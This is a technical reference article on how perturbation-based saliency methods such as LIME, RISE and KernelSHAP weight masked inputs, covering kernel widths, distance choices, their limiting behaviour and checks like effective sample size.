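# Weighting and selecting masks in perturbation-based saliency explanations such as LIME

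## How masked inputs become a saliency map

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affected a model's output. For a photograph, the map is usually a heatmap over the image, and a reader can use it to check whether a classifier's answer of "lion" is based on the animal or on the grass around it. Perturbation-based methods hide random parts of the image, run the model on each altered copy, and use the outputs to work out which parts mattered. They don't use the model's gradients, weights or architecture, so the same code can explain any classifier that accepts an image and returns a number.

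*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the outputs for masked inputs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead takes a weighted average of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places both in a family of 26 methods and describes each by how it removes parts of the input, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each part's influence. It lists LIME's summary as "additive model" and RISE's as "mean when included". Masks are weighted in this summarising step, and the weighting can go wrong even when the rest of the procedure is sound.

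### Masks, superpixels and fill

Let f be the classifier's score for one class on one image. A mask marks each part of the image as kept (1) or hidden (0). Masking pixel by pixel is impractical because a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2 to the power 50,176 possible masks. Petsiuk and colleagues also warn that small pixel-level changes can change a classifier's score considerably.

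Both methods therefore mask larger units. LIME cuts the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that each mask keeps or hides whole. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of an indigo bunting, which the segmentation algorithm quickshift divides into 84 superpixels. RISE, which needs no segmentation, draws a coarse grid of zeros and ones (7 × 7 in the original experiments), enlarges it to the size of the image with smooth interpolation, and shifts the result by a random number of pixels. The enlarged masks have soft edges with values between 0 and 1, so pixels near an edge are dimmed rather than fully hidden.

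The image version of LIME keeps or hides each superpixel with equal probability, and the RISE experiments also drew 0 and 1 with equal probability. The original LIME paper instead describes choosing at random how many units to keep, then choosing which ones. With equal probabilities, nearly every mask hides about half of the image, while the method in the LIME paper also produces masks that hide very little.

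A classifier needs a complete image, so the method must replace the hidden parts with something, called the fill. By default, LIME's image version fills each hidden superpixel with its own mean colour, but it can use a fixed colour such as black instead. RISE multiplies the image by the mask, which turns hidden pixels black. The choice of fill can determine what the map shows. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that a superpixel may score near zero, however important it is, if its fill closely resembles it. For example, filling a patch of even blue sky with its mean colour barely changes it. Rashid and colleagues found that on the bunting photograph, mean-colour fill left most of the outputs near the top of the range, while black fill spread them across the whole range.

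An image with superpixels blacked out looks like little in the training data, so the classifier may respond more to the black regions than to the loss of what they cover. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes LIME-G, a variant of LIME that changes only the fill, using a generative model to replace the masked regions with plausible content. Whatever the fill, a superpixel's score is meaningful only relative to what replaced it.

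Each mask requires one run of the model. LIME uses 1,000 masks by default; in 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. Running the model takes most of the computing time, so anyone who stores the masks and outputs can recombine them under a different weighting with little extra computation.

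### Regression and averaging

After N model calls there is a table with N rows, each holding a mask's bits and the output on the corresponding image. LIME adds a proximity weight to each row, a number that depends on how far the masked input lies from the original, and fits a surrogate to the table. The surrogate is a linear model with one coefficient per superpixel. Following Garreau and Mardaoui's account of the default implementation, the fit minimises

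Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where zᵢ is the i-th mask, yᵢ the output on it, πᵢ its proximity weight and β₀ an intercept. The last term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. With 1,000 masks and around 100 superpixels Garreau and Mardaoui treat it as negligible. The coefficients β are the saliency map: each one estimates how much the output rises when the mask keeps that superpixel instead of hiding it. Users usually see the handful of superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, or a heatmap of all of them.

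RISE starts from a definition. The importance of a pixel is the expected output over random masks, given that the mask keeps that pixel:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M a random mask, λ now stands for a pixel, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. To turn this into something computable, Petsiuk and colleagues write the conditional expectation as a sum over masks. Masks that hide the pixel drop out of the sum, and the remainder needs dividing by the probability that a mask keeps the pixel, which equals the expected mask value E[M]. Estimating the sum from N sampled masks gives

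S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

To compute the saliency map, the method multiplies each mask by the output it produced, adds up the results, and divides by N times the expected mask value. The weights in this sum are output weights. There is no proximity weight, so a mask that hides nearly everything counts as much as one that hides a single patch if the model returns the same score for both.

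### One example, both ways

An example calculated for this reference illustrates the difference. An image has three superpixels, and the classifier's output is exactly 0.1 + 0.6 z₁ + 0.2 z₂, so the third superpixel has no effect. There are only eight possible masks, so sampling is unnecessary.

| z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
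| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Regression without a penalty gives the three superpixels coefficients of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, with an intercept of 0.1. For RISE, the outputs for the four masks that keep the first superpixel add up to 3.2, and dividing by 8 × 0.5 gives a score of 0.8. The sums for the second and third superpixels are 2.4 and 2.0, which give scores of 0.6 and 0.5.

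So a superpixel that does nothing scores 0.5 under RISE, close behind one that has a real effect. The ranking is right and the zero point is wrong. The 0.5 is simply the mean output over all eight masks, and every superpixel's score contains it. Garreau and Mardaoui supply the bridge between the two results. They show that as LIME's kernel width (the parameter that sets how fast proximity weights fall with distance) grows without limit, the coefficient for superpixel j approaches

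2 · ( E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f] )

The first expectation is the RISE score and the second is the mean output. Substituting the numbers gives 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 for the first region, 0.2 for the second and 0 for the third. With a very wide kernel and the same masks and fill, LIME and RISE scores differ only by an offset and a factor of two. Later software often removes the offset. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) describes a debiased RISE whose scores for irrelevant regions are close to zero, and the *RISEStack* class in xaitk-saliency, an open-source saliency toolkit, debiases by default.

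LIME avoids the offset because its regression includes an intercept, which some accounts leave out of their formulas. *GLIME* (2023), for instance, writes LIME's regression with only the coefficients. Fitting that formula as written to these eight masks would give coefficients of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05, and the irrelevant superpixel would again receive a little credit.

Because the output in this example is an exact sum of separate effects, any set of positive proximity weights on the eight masks gives the same coefficients. The weights matter when superpixels interact, for example if the output is 1 when the mask keeps both the first and second superpixels, and 0 otherwise. Equal weights then give coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This agrees with Garreau and Mardaoui's result that, for a detector whose shape spans p superpixels, each of them receives a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). If all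 the weight is instead on the full image and the three masks that hide one superpixel each, the coefficients become 1, 1 and 0. Both answers are defensible, because near the original image hiding either of the first two superpixels reduces the output to 0, while across all masks hiding one often changes nothing because the other is already hidden. LIME's proximity weights determine which of these effects the coefficients reflect. In RISE, the weights are the model's responses to the masked images, so equal weights would produce only a count of how often each pixel was visible.

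### Two distances

Papers on masking methods use the word "distance" for two different quantities. In LIME, it means the distance between the masked input and the original. The default image version calculates this by comparing the mask with a vector of ones, which represents the original image. The result depends only on how many superpixels the mask hides, so it can be computed before running the model.

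The other distance is measured between model outputs. Many models turn an input into an embedding, a vector placed so that similar inputs lie close together. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) set out to explain why two inputs, such as a photograph of a bee and a photograph of a fly, end up near each other or far apart in the embedding space. They mask the bee photograph, embed each masked copy, and measure its distance to the embedding of the fly photograph, the reference item. They explain this distance as RISE explains the class score, whereas LIME uses its distance only to weight each observation.

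Two methods can use the same reference but measure different distances. *RELAX* (2021) compares the embedding of a masked input with the embedding of the same input unmasked. The reference is the original input, as in LIME, but the comparison happens after the model has processed both inputs. A low similarity is evidence that the mask hid something informative. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, confuses these distances when it describes the proximity weight as a comparison of the model's predictions on the two inputs, since its formula compares the masks.

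Confusing the two distances matters in practice because they fail for unrelated reasons. With 84 superpixels and a fair coin flip for each, about 95% of masks keep between 33 and 51 of them (own calculation). LIME's distances therefore bunch together because of the coin flips, whatever the classifier. Embedding distances can bunch together even when the masks vary a great deal, because the embedding barely moves relative to the reference item. Meijer and Bos found differences that were typically below 0.0001, too small to serve as weights. Adjusting LIME's kernel width does not fix that problem, nor would a more responsive embedding model spread out LIME's distances.

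### Two artefacts

Nearly equal mask weights and extremely unequal ones both create false structure in a saliency map, but the structure looks different in each case.

Coverage noise arises when random masks happen to keep some pixels more often than others. It looks like a blotchy haze over the whole image, brighter where pixels were kept more often. Suppose a classifier returns 0.5 whatever the mask, so that the correct map is flat. If five of eight masks keep one superpixel and three keep another, RISE divides each superpixel's summed scores by the expected count of four and returns 0.625 and 0.375, a clear contrast even though neither superpixel affects the output. LIME avoids this error because its intercept absorbs a constant output, but random sampling still disturbs its coefficients when superpixels interact. Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which RISE finds the important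 features but leaves noise in the background, which they attribute partly to the limited sample of masks. Adding masks reduces the noise slowly. When Meijer and Bos repeated their method with different random masks, the average spread between maps for the bee and the fly fell from 0.139 with 100 masks to 0.031 with 2,000, about what the square-root law for random samples predicts.

Mask imprint appears when a few masks carry nearly all the weight. The hard-edged or blocky outline of a single random mask then shows in the saliency map and can look like a finding. In the three-superpixel example, if the mask that keeps the first and third superpixels held all the weight, a weighted average of masks would score those two equally, although the third has no effect. Regression has the same problem. With fewer effective masks than superpixels, the data cannot determine the coefficients uniquely,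 so the ridge penalty selects a combination of the few heavily weighted masks, and their shapes show in the map. Meijer and Bos encountered this when they used an exponential function to spread out their nearly equal distances. Often too few masks kept a significant weight, and masking artefacts appeared in the maps. Drawing more masks helps little, since most of the new ones will also receive almost no weight.

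## Choosing LIME's distance and kernel

LIME turns the distance D between a mask and the original input into a proximity weight with an exponential kernel:

π = √( exp(−D² / σ²) ) = exp( −D² / (2σ²) )

Here σ is the kernel width. The original input gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as D grows. LIME's documentation lists a default distance and width for each kind of data. The last column gives the weight of a mask that hides half of the parts (own calculations).

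| Data | Distance | Kernel width | Weight with half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Text | cosine | 25 | 0.50 |
| Tables | Euclidean | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.64 |

For text, the parts are the distinct words of a document. For tables, LIME divides each column into ranges and "hides" a column by replacing its value with one drawn from a different range.

The kernel widths for text and images are equivalent, although the one for text looks a hundred times larger. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that the text code, as of 12 October 2020, multiplies the cosine distance by 100 before applying the kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the same exponential, with the 2 in the denominator, for the tabular code as of April 2022.

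Other accounts write the defaults differently, which changes the weights. The code gives a half-kept mask a weight of 0.50. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) leaves out the outer square root and takes 0.25 as the square of the width, which gives 0.71. Leaving out the root but taking 0.25 as the width itself gives 0.25. For text, the paper sets σ² to 25 without multiplying the distance by 100, which raises the weight of a half-kept mask to 0.997 and makes the kernel almost flat.

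Sources also disagree on the default kernel width for tabular data. For 16 columns, the default in LIME's documentation works out to 3.0. Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as √(0.75d), where d is the number of columns, which gives 3.5. Lin and colleagues set σ² to 0.75√d, which gives a width of 1.7, and apply it to the cosine distance instead of the Euclidean one. If a paper reports "LIME with default settings" from its own reimplementation, its kernel may therefore differ from the package's.

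Wrappers can also change the default kernel width. DIANNA, an open-source explanation toolkit, sets it to 25 for images (*Source code for lime_image*). LIME multiplies distances by 100 only for text, so with its cosine distance for images, a mask that keeps half the segments gets a weight of 0.9999 (own calculation), which makes the regression almost unweighted.

### Only the number of hidden parts counts

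Suppose a mask keeps m of n parts. Its dot product with the vector of ones that represents the original is m, and the lengths of the two vectors are √m and √n. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore √(m/n), and the cosine distance is

D = 1 − √(m/n)

For a mask that keeps half the parts, the cosine distance is 0.293, and a kernel of width 0.25 gives a weight of exp(−0.0858/0.125), or 0.50. The Euclidean distance D is the square root of the number of hidden parts, because each hidden part contributes a difference of 1.

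A mask that hides the lion's face therefore gets the same weight as one that hides a patch of grass, and a superpixel covering a third of the photograph counts no more than a tiny one. For binary masks, the distance, kernel and width together determine only the shape of the curve along which a mask's weight falls as it hides more parts. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance changes that shape but can't change how the masks rank.

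Cosine and Euclidean distances can differ greatly in scale. Cosine distance depends on the fraction of parts kept and never exceeds 1, while Euclidean distance depends on the number hidden, so it grows with the number of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended Euclidean distance for images, as SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* notes, but the package defaults to cosine. If a user switches to Euclidean distance and leaves the width at 0.25, a mask with one hidden superpixel gets a weight of 0.0003, and a mask with 42 of 84 hidden gets about 10 to the power −146 (own calculations). This is an easy mistake because LIME's image explainer takes the width when the user creates it, but takes the distance later, when it explains an image.

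The tabular default avoids this by letting the width grow with the distance. Its factor of √n cancels the √n in the largest possible Euclidean distance, so the weights run from 1 down to 0.41 whatever the number of columns. The same correction works for other Minkowski distances, the family that includes Manhattan distance (order 1) and Euclidean distance (order 2). On binary masks the distance of order k is h^(1/k), where h is the number of hidden parts, so the matching width is 0.75 · n^(1/k). The weight then becomes

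π = exp( −(h/n)^(2/k) / 1.125 )

With this rule, every order gives a weight of 1 when nothing is hidden and 0.41 when everything is. The orders differ only between these extremes. A mask that keeps half the parts gets 0.80 under Manhattan distance, 0.64 under Euclidean distance and 0.57 at order 3 (own calculations). Without the rule, switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance but keeping the Euclidean width would cut that mask's weight from 0.64 to less than one hundred-millionth for an input with 84 parts. Comparing distances at a fixed width therefore mostly measures the effect of the width. On continuous features that LIME has not divided into ranges, the order also affects which samples count as close, and matching the widths removes only part of the difference.

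### The narrow and the wide limit

Lin and colleagues describe LIME's behaviour at both extremes of the width. Write f(S) for the output when the mask keeps exactly the parts in the set S. As the width shrinks towards zero, LIME's coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores, which compare the full input with the input missing one part:

φᵢ = f(all parts) − f(all parts except i)

As the width grows without limit, they approach the Banzhaf value, a measure that comes from the study of voting power. It averages the effect of adding part i over every possible combination of the other parts:

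φᵢ = (1 / 2^(n−1)) · Σ_S [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

As the kernel widens, all weights approach 1, so in the limit LIME fits an ordinary regression to all the masks. Over the complete set of masks, keeping one superpixel is uncorrelated with keeping another. Each coefficient is therefore the mean output with the superpixel kept minus the mean output with it hidden. Each mask that keeps superpixel i can be paired with the otherwise identical mask that hides it, so this difference is the Banzhaf average. Lin and colleagues base this step on an earlier result by Hammer and Holzman.

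They argue, with numerical evidence but no proof, that in the narrow limit only the full mask and the masks with one part hidden keep any influence. A short argument proves this when the regression uses every mask and has no ridge penalty. The surrogate has an intercept and n coefficients, so it can fit the full mask and the n masks with one hidden part exactly. As the width shrinks, the weights of masks with two or more hidden parts become negligible relative to those of masks that hide one. Any remaining error on the n + 1 most heavily weighted masks would then add more to the weighted loss than all the other errors combined, so in the limit the fit must match those n + 1 outputs, which makes its coefficients the leave-one-out scores.

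In practice, narrowing the kernel does not reach this limit. If a fair coin flip decides whether to hide each of 84 superpixels, a sample of 1,000 masks will almost never include one that hides only a single superpixel. The weight would instead be concentrated on the unmasked original, which LIME puts first in its table, and on the random masks that hide the fewest superpixels. The ridge penalty also starts to matter, because it stays fixed while the smaller weights reduce the outputs' influence on the fit. At a width of 0.1, a mask that keeps half the superpixels has a weight of 0.014, and with 84 superpixels and 1,000 masks the penalty would shrink the coefficients by about a sixth (own rough calculation).

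LIME's examples encourage users to read the coefficients as leave-one-out scores. In an introduction in the LIME repository, a random forest assigns a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, and the introduction reports that deleting both brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The subtraction works when words contribute nearly independently. When they interact, a coefficient at the default width averages the word's effect over documents that have lost many of their words, so it may not predict the effect of deleting that word alone.

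Lin and colleagues also found a statistical reason to prefer the wide limit. They bounded how much a map can change when the vector of outputs on the masked inputs changes by a given Euclidean distance. Among methods that average a part's effects and weight them only by mask size, the Banzhaf value can change least and leave-one-out can change most. For ten parts, their formulas give maximum amplification factors of 0.06 and 3.3. The advantage comes from averaging over many outputs, so it applies to errors scattered across masks. If the change is measured by the largest change in any single output, their bound is the same for both methods.

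### The Shapley kernel

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but uses a different kernel, which makes the coefficients equal Shapley values. Like the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value averages the effect of adding a part to combinations of the others, but it gives each size of combination the same total weight. Under the Banzhaf value, combinations of about half the parts dominate because there are so many of them.

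For a mask that keeps m of n parts, the Shapley kernel is

π(m) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, m) · m · (n − m) )

where C(n, m) is the number of masks that keep m parts. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. The coefficients then add up to the difference between those two outputs. For ten parts, the table compares this curve with LIME's defaults, scaling the Shapley weights so that the largest finite one is 1 (own calculations).

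| Parts kept of 10 | LIME, cosine, width 0.25 | LIME, Euclidean, width 0.75√10 | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.41 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

LIME gives a mask less weight the more superpixels it hides. The Shapley kernel is symmetrical, so a mask that shows only one superpixel gets the same weight as a mask that hides only one. Because the Shapley kernel gives some of its largest weights to the masks furthest from the original image, it isn't a proximity weight, and no setting of LIME's kernel width can reproduce it.

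The differences matter when superpixels depend on one another. Suppose that a classifier returns 1 only if all three of the relevant superpixels are visible, or alternatively that it returns 1 if any of the three is. Each superpixel then receives the following score (own calculations):

| Score | All three needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.25 |
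| Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Leave-one-out gives each superpixel full credit in the first case and none in the second. In the second case, hiding any one superpixel changes nothing because the other two still suffice. This is a serious drawback for photographs, which often contain redundant evidence, such as two animals of the same species. Narrowing LIME's kernel makes the surrogate more faithful near the original image but also hides redundant evidence. The Banzhaf and Shapley values give credit in both cases, but neither distinguishes between them.

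### What the coefficients estimate between the limits

Garreau and von Luxburg derived what tabular LIME's coefficients converge to at any width when the number of samples is large. The tabular code divides each column into p ranges, four by default, with equal shares of the training data in each. Every perturbed row falls into the original's range with probability 1/p, independently for each column. With Euclidean distance, each column that leaves its range multiplies the weight by the same factor, exp(−1/(2σ²)). The authors express the coefficient through two weighted averages of the output. Rearranged, their formula becomes (own calculation)

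βⱼ = E_w[ f | column j in its range ] − E_w[ f | column j outside it ]

where E_w is the average after weighting. Because the weight is a product with one factor per column, weighting has the same effect as changing the probability that each column stays in its range, from 1/p to

q = 1 / ( 1 + (p − 1) · exp(−1/(2σ²)) )

Each coefficient is therefore the effect of one column when each of the others stays in place with probability q, and the kernel width sets q. A very narrow kernel pushes q to 1, which gives leave-one-out. A very wide kernel leaves q at 1/p, which gives the Banzhaf value when there are two ranges.

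It also shows that the default weighting has little effect. With 16 columns and four ranges, the default width raises q only from 25% to 26%, and reaching 90% would take a width of about 0.4 instead of 3 (own calculations). Garreau and von Luxburg found that columns the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, but that at certain widths a column the model uses can also get a coefficient of zero.

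Cosine weights don't factorise, but the image version behaves similarly. For the earlier classifier, which returns 1 only when a mask keeps both the first and second superpixels, the wide limit gives each a coefficient of 0.5 and leave-one-out gives 1. At LIME's default width, a regression over all possible masks gives 0.77 if the image has three superpixels, 0.58 if it has ten, and about 0.51 if it has 84 (own calculations). With three superpixels, the third also gets a coefficient of 0.01 because the weights don't factorise, even though it doesn't affect the classifier's output.

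The same width of 0.25 therefore gives a fairly local explanation when the image is coarsely segmented and an almost global one when it is finely segmented. For the typical heavily weighted mask to keep 90% of 84 superpixels, the width would have to be about 0.012, a twentieth of the default (own calculation). Lin and colleagues reached the same conclusion numerically, finding almost no difference between LIME at its defaults and the Banzhaf value with 10 to 25 features. Their cosine kernels were wider than the one in the code, so the match is less close than they report when there are few superpixels, but it is very close at the numbers that segmentation algorithms usually produce.

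LIME samples text differently. Mardaoui and Garreau describe how the text code first draws the number of words to remove, uniformly from one to all of them, and then draws which words. Lightly and heavily masked documents are therefore much more common than under coin flips, and the coefficients no longer approach the Banzhaf value as the kernel widens. For a model that returns 1 if r particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, their formulas imply that each of those words gets a coefficient of about 6/((r + 1)(r + 2)) in this limit when the document is long. This is 0.30 for three words, compared with a Banzhaf value of 0.25, and 0.20 for four words, compared with 0.125 (own calculations).

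Mardaoui and Garreau tested their theory on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The model returned 1 if the review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times with default settings, and the coefficients matched the theory's predictions, with "food" well ahead of the other two words. In the limit of a wide kernel and for a long review, the coefficients are about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others (own calculation). Averaging over many masks therefore recovers the model's rule in this example. Leave-one-out, a strictly local comparison, would miss the rule and score all three words zero, because the review meets both conditions and deleting any one word leaves the output at 1.

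A change in width can also flip the sign of a coefficient. In another of their examples, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, on the scale where the default is 0.25. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width and considered the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In both papers, the number of samples that guarantees stable coefficients grows exponentially in 1/σ². These guarantees are very conservative, and the 100 runs at the default settings were much more stable than the guarantee for text would suggest, but it is clear that narrow kernels need far more samples.

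### Does weighting help at all?

If default LIME is close to an unweighted regression, removing the weights should make little difference. Ansari tested this on image classifiers in *ULIME*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada. Ansari compared LIME with an unnormalised distance, with the normalised distance that the package uses by default, and with every weight set to 1. Across datasets and models, the unnormalised distance produced poor explanations, while the normalised distance and the uniform weights produced similarly high-quality explanations. Ansari therefore proposed ULIME, which drops the weighting step, so there is no distance to choose.

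The arithmetic above explains both findings. Unnormalised distances grow with the number of superpixels, so a width chosen for a normalised distance gives almost every mask a negligible weight. With normalised distances, typical masks have weights of around 0.5, and multiplying every row of a regression by the same number changes the coefficients only through the penalty.

ULIME's result is good evidence that the default proximity weights contribute little to image explanations. It is much weaker evidence against locality itself, because LIME never produced a strongly local explanation to compare when it used coin-flip masks and a normalised distance. A fair test would need masks that hide only a few superpixels, and enough of these masks to fit the surrogate.

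An unnormalised kernel isn't always a mistake either. The R package localModel includes *gaussian_kernel*, which gives a sample with h changed features a weight of exp(−h). If each feature has an even chance of changing, this weighting is equivalent to keeping each one unchanged with probability 0.73 (own calculation). That probability is the same with 10 features or 84, whereas LIME's normalised defaults approach an unweighted regression as features are added. However, the number of samples *gaussian_kernel* needs rises steeply with the number of features.

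### Making the choices in order

The distance has to be chosen before the kernel width, because the width only has meaning relative to a distance. Cosine distance is a reasonable choice for binary masks of images and text, if only because it keeps results comparable with LIME's defaults. Euclidean distance has an advantage when the code hides parts independently, because its weights factorise. Parts that the model ignores therefore get a coefficient of exactly zero in the large-sample limit, and the width translates directly into a probability of keeping each part. Neither distance takes size into account, so anyone who needs large superpixels to count for more than small ones has to supply a different distance.

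Cosine distance needs no normalisation, but a Minkowski distance of order k needs a kernel width proportional to n^(1/k), where n is the number of superpixels. Otherwise, the same setting is not comparable across images with different n. Leaving the distance unnormalised makes sense only if the user wants a fixed degree of locality and can run the extra model calls.

The width should then depend on what the map is meant to show. For the effect of removing a single superpixel, computing leave-one-out scores directly is better than narrowing the kernel. With 84 superpixels, this takes 85 model calls, compared with LIME's default of 1,000, and involves no random sampling. For finding which parts matter across many partial views, a wide kernel is appropriate, and its exact width hardly matters. Intermediate widths need more care because coefficients can change sign there. Refitting the surrogate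 to the stored outputs at half and double the chosen width shows which coefficients depend on the choice. Published results should state the kernel formula as well as the width, since "a width of 0.25" can describe at least three different kernels.

Refitting once more with every weight set to 1 tests whether weighting is needed at all. If the map stays the same, the proximity weights have no effect on it, and dropping them removes two settings that a reader would otherwise have to check. If the map changes, superpixels may interact and the kernel may be isolating their effect near the original image, or a few masks may dominate the fit.

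## Checking whether proximity weights still tell masks apart

Proximity weights affect a map only if they differ between masks, but if they differ too much, a few masks dominate the result. Both problems are easy to check for before running the model. The sampling rule, distance measure and kernel width determine the spread of the weights, because a mask's weight depends only on how many parts it hides.

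### Why coin-flip masks get similar weights

Suppose each of d superpixels stays visible with probability one half. The number kept then has a mean of d/2 and a variance of d/4. Dividing by d gives the kept fraction, which has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of

1 / (2√d)

As d grows, more of the masks leave about half the image visible, and their weights become more similar. The table shows this for LIME's default image settings, cosine distance with a width of 0.25 (own calculations).

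| Superpixels | Standard deviation of kept fraction | Weight one deviation above the mean | Weight one deviation below | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 83% of N |
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 95% of N |
| 84 | 0.055 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 97% of N |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 99% of N |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 99.7% of N |

Effective sample size, in the last column, is the number of equally weighted masks that the weighted set is worth:

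ESS = (Σᵢ πᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all N weights are the same and 1 when a single mask has all the weight. Divided by N, it equals 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. When a mask keeps about half the features, the logarithm of the default weight rises by about 3.3 per unit of kept fraction, so c is about 3.3/(2√d). The effective sample size is then roughly N/(1 + 2.7/d).

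A high effective sample size here means that the kernel gives the masks nearly equal weight, although a high value is usually welcome because the weighting wastes little data. The kernel shifts the average mask towards the unmasked image by less than one superpixel, however many superpixels there are. With 50 superpixels, weighting raises the average number kept from 25 to 25.8, and with 1,000 it raises it from 500 to 500.8 (own calculations).

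This happens because of the coin flips, and a large number of parts is not enough to cause it on its own. For LIME's text masks, the number of words to remove is drawn uniformly from one to all of them, and the effective sample size under the same kernel is about 66% of N, whatever the length of the document (own calculation).

### When a few masks take all the weight

The opposite failure needs only a mismatch between distance and width. With unnormalised Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, a mask with h hidden parts gets a weight of

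π = exp( −h / (2 × 0.25²) ) = exp(−8h)

Hiding one more superpixel divides a mask's weight by about 3,000. With 84 superpixels, the least-masked of 1,000 random masks typically hides about 28 and has a weight of only about 10 to the power −97 (own calculations). A mask that hides 29 has almost no influence compared with it. The unmasked original has a weight of 1, so it alone determines the fit.

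A single row can't determine 84 coefficients. The intercept reproduces the model's output on the original image, and the ridge penalty pushes the coefficients to zero because the other rows have too little weight to counteract it. *s-LIME* (2022) shows this failure at a kernel width of 0.1, where nearly all the weight sat on the explained instance and the surrogate predicted a constant. At a width of 100, the weights were less skewed and the explanation was no longer trivial.

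Cosine distance can fail in the same way if the kernel width is small enough. The next table covers 84 superpixels and 1,000 random masks, excluding the original image (own calculations, rounded).

| Kernel width | Effective sample size | Total weight | Share of each coefficient left by a ridge penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 970 | 500 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 450 | 21 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.01 | under 1% |

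At a width of 0.05, the regression estimates 84 coefficients from about 20 effective masks, and the penalty removes almost all of what those masks could determine.

Total weight belongs in the table because effective sample size doesn't measure shrinkage. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the effective sample size unchanged but alters the balance between the data and the penalty. For coin-flip masks with similar weights, the penalty shrinks each coefficient to roughly W/(W + 4λ) of its unpenalized size, where W is the total weight and λ the penalty. If each of 1,000 masks had a weight of 0.001, the effective sample size would be 1,000, the highest possible, yet a penalty of 1 would shrink every coefficient to about a fifth of its size. *GLIME* traces much of LIME's instability to small weights that let the penalty dominate.

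Uniform shrinkage of the coefficients doesn't change the ranking of the superpixels, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum hides the shrinkage. It still matters to anyone who reads a coefficient as a change in the model's output. When only a few masks have any weight, the ranking changes too, and the map may show the imprint of those masks.

### What happens to distances in high dimensions

The crowding of the masks is an instance of a general result from database research. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, studied searches for the stored point closest to a query point. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point in d dimensions. Their theorem holds the number of data points fixed and requires that, for some positive constant p,

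Var( Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ] ) → 0 as d → ∞

If the spread of the distances becomes negligible relative to their average, then for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest approaches 1. Being the nearest point then no longer means being much closer than the others.

Independent, identically distributed dimensions meet the condition, but so do some strongly dependent ones. In one of the paper's examples, every dimension is correlated with every other, and each new one has a larger variance. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest point when the data had one dimension, but only four times as far when the data had twenty.

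The condition fails when the data vary in fewer independent directions than they have coordinates. If each point's coordinates are all equal, the points lie on a line, and adding coordinates leaves the contrast between distances unchanged. Points on a plane inside a high-dimensional space also keep their contrast. So do tight clusters, provided the query falls inside one. The points in that cluster are then clearly closer to the query than the rest, although they may be hard to tell apart. A data point that matches the query exactly is another exception. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger likewise objected that arguments against nearest-neighbour search in high dimensions rest on over-restrictive assumptions.

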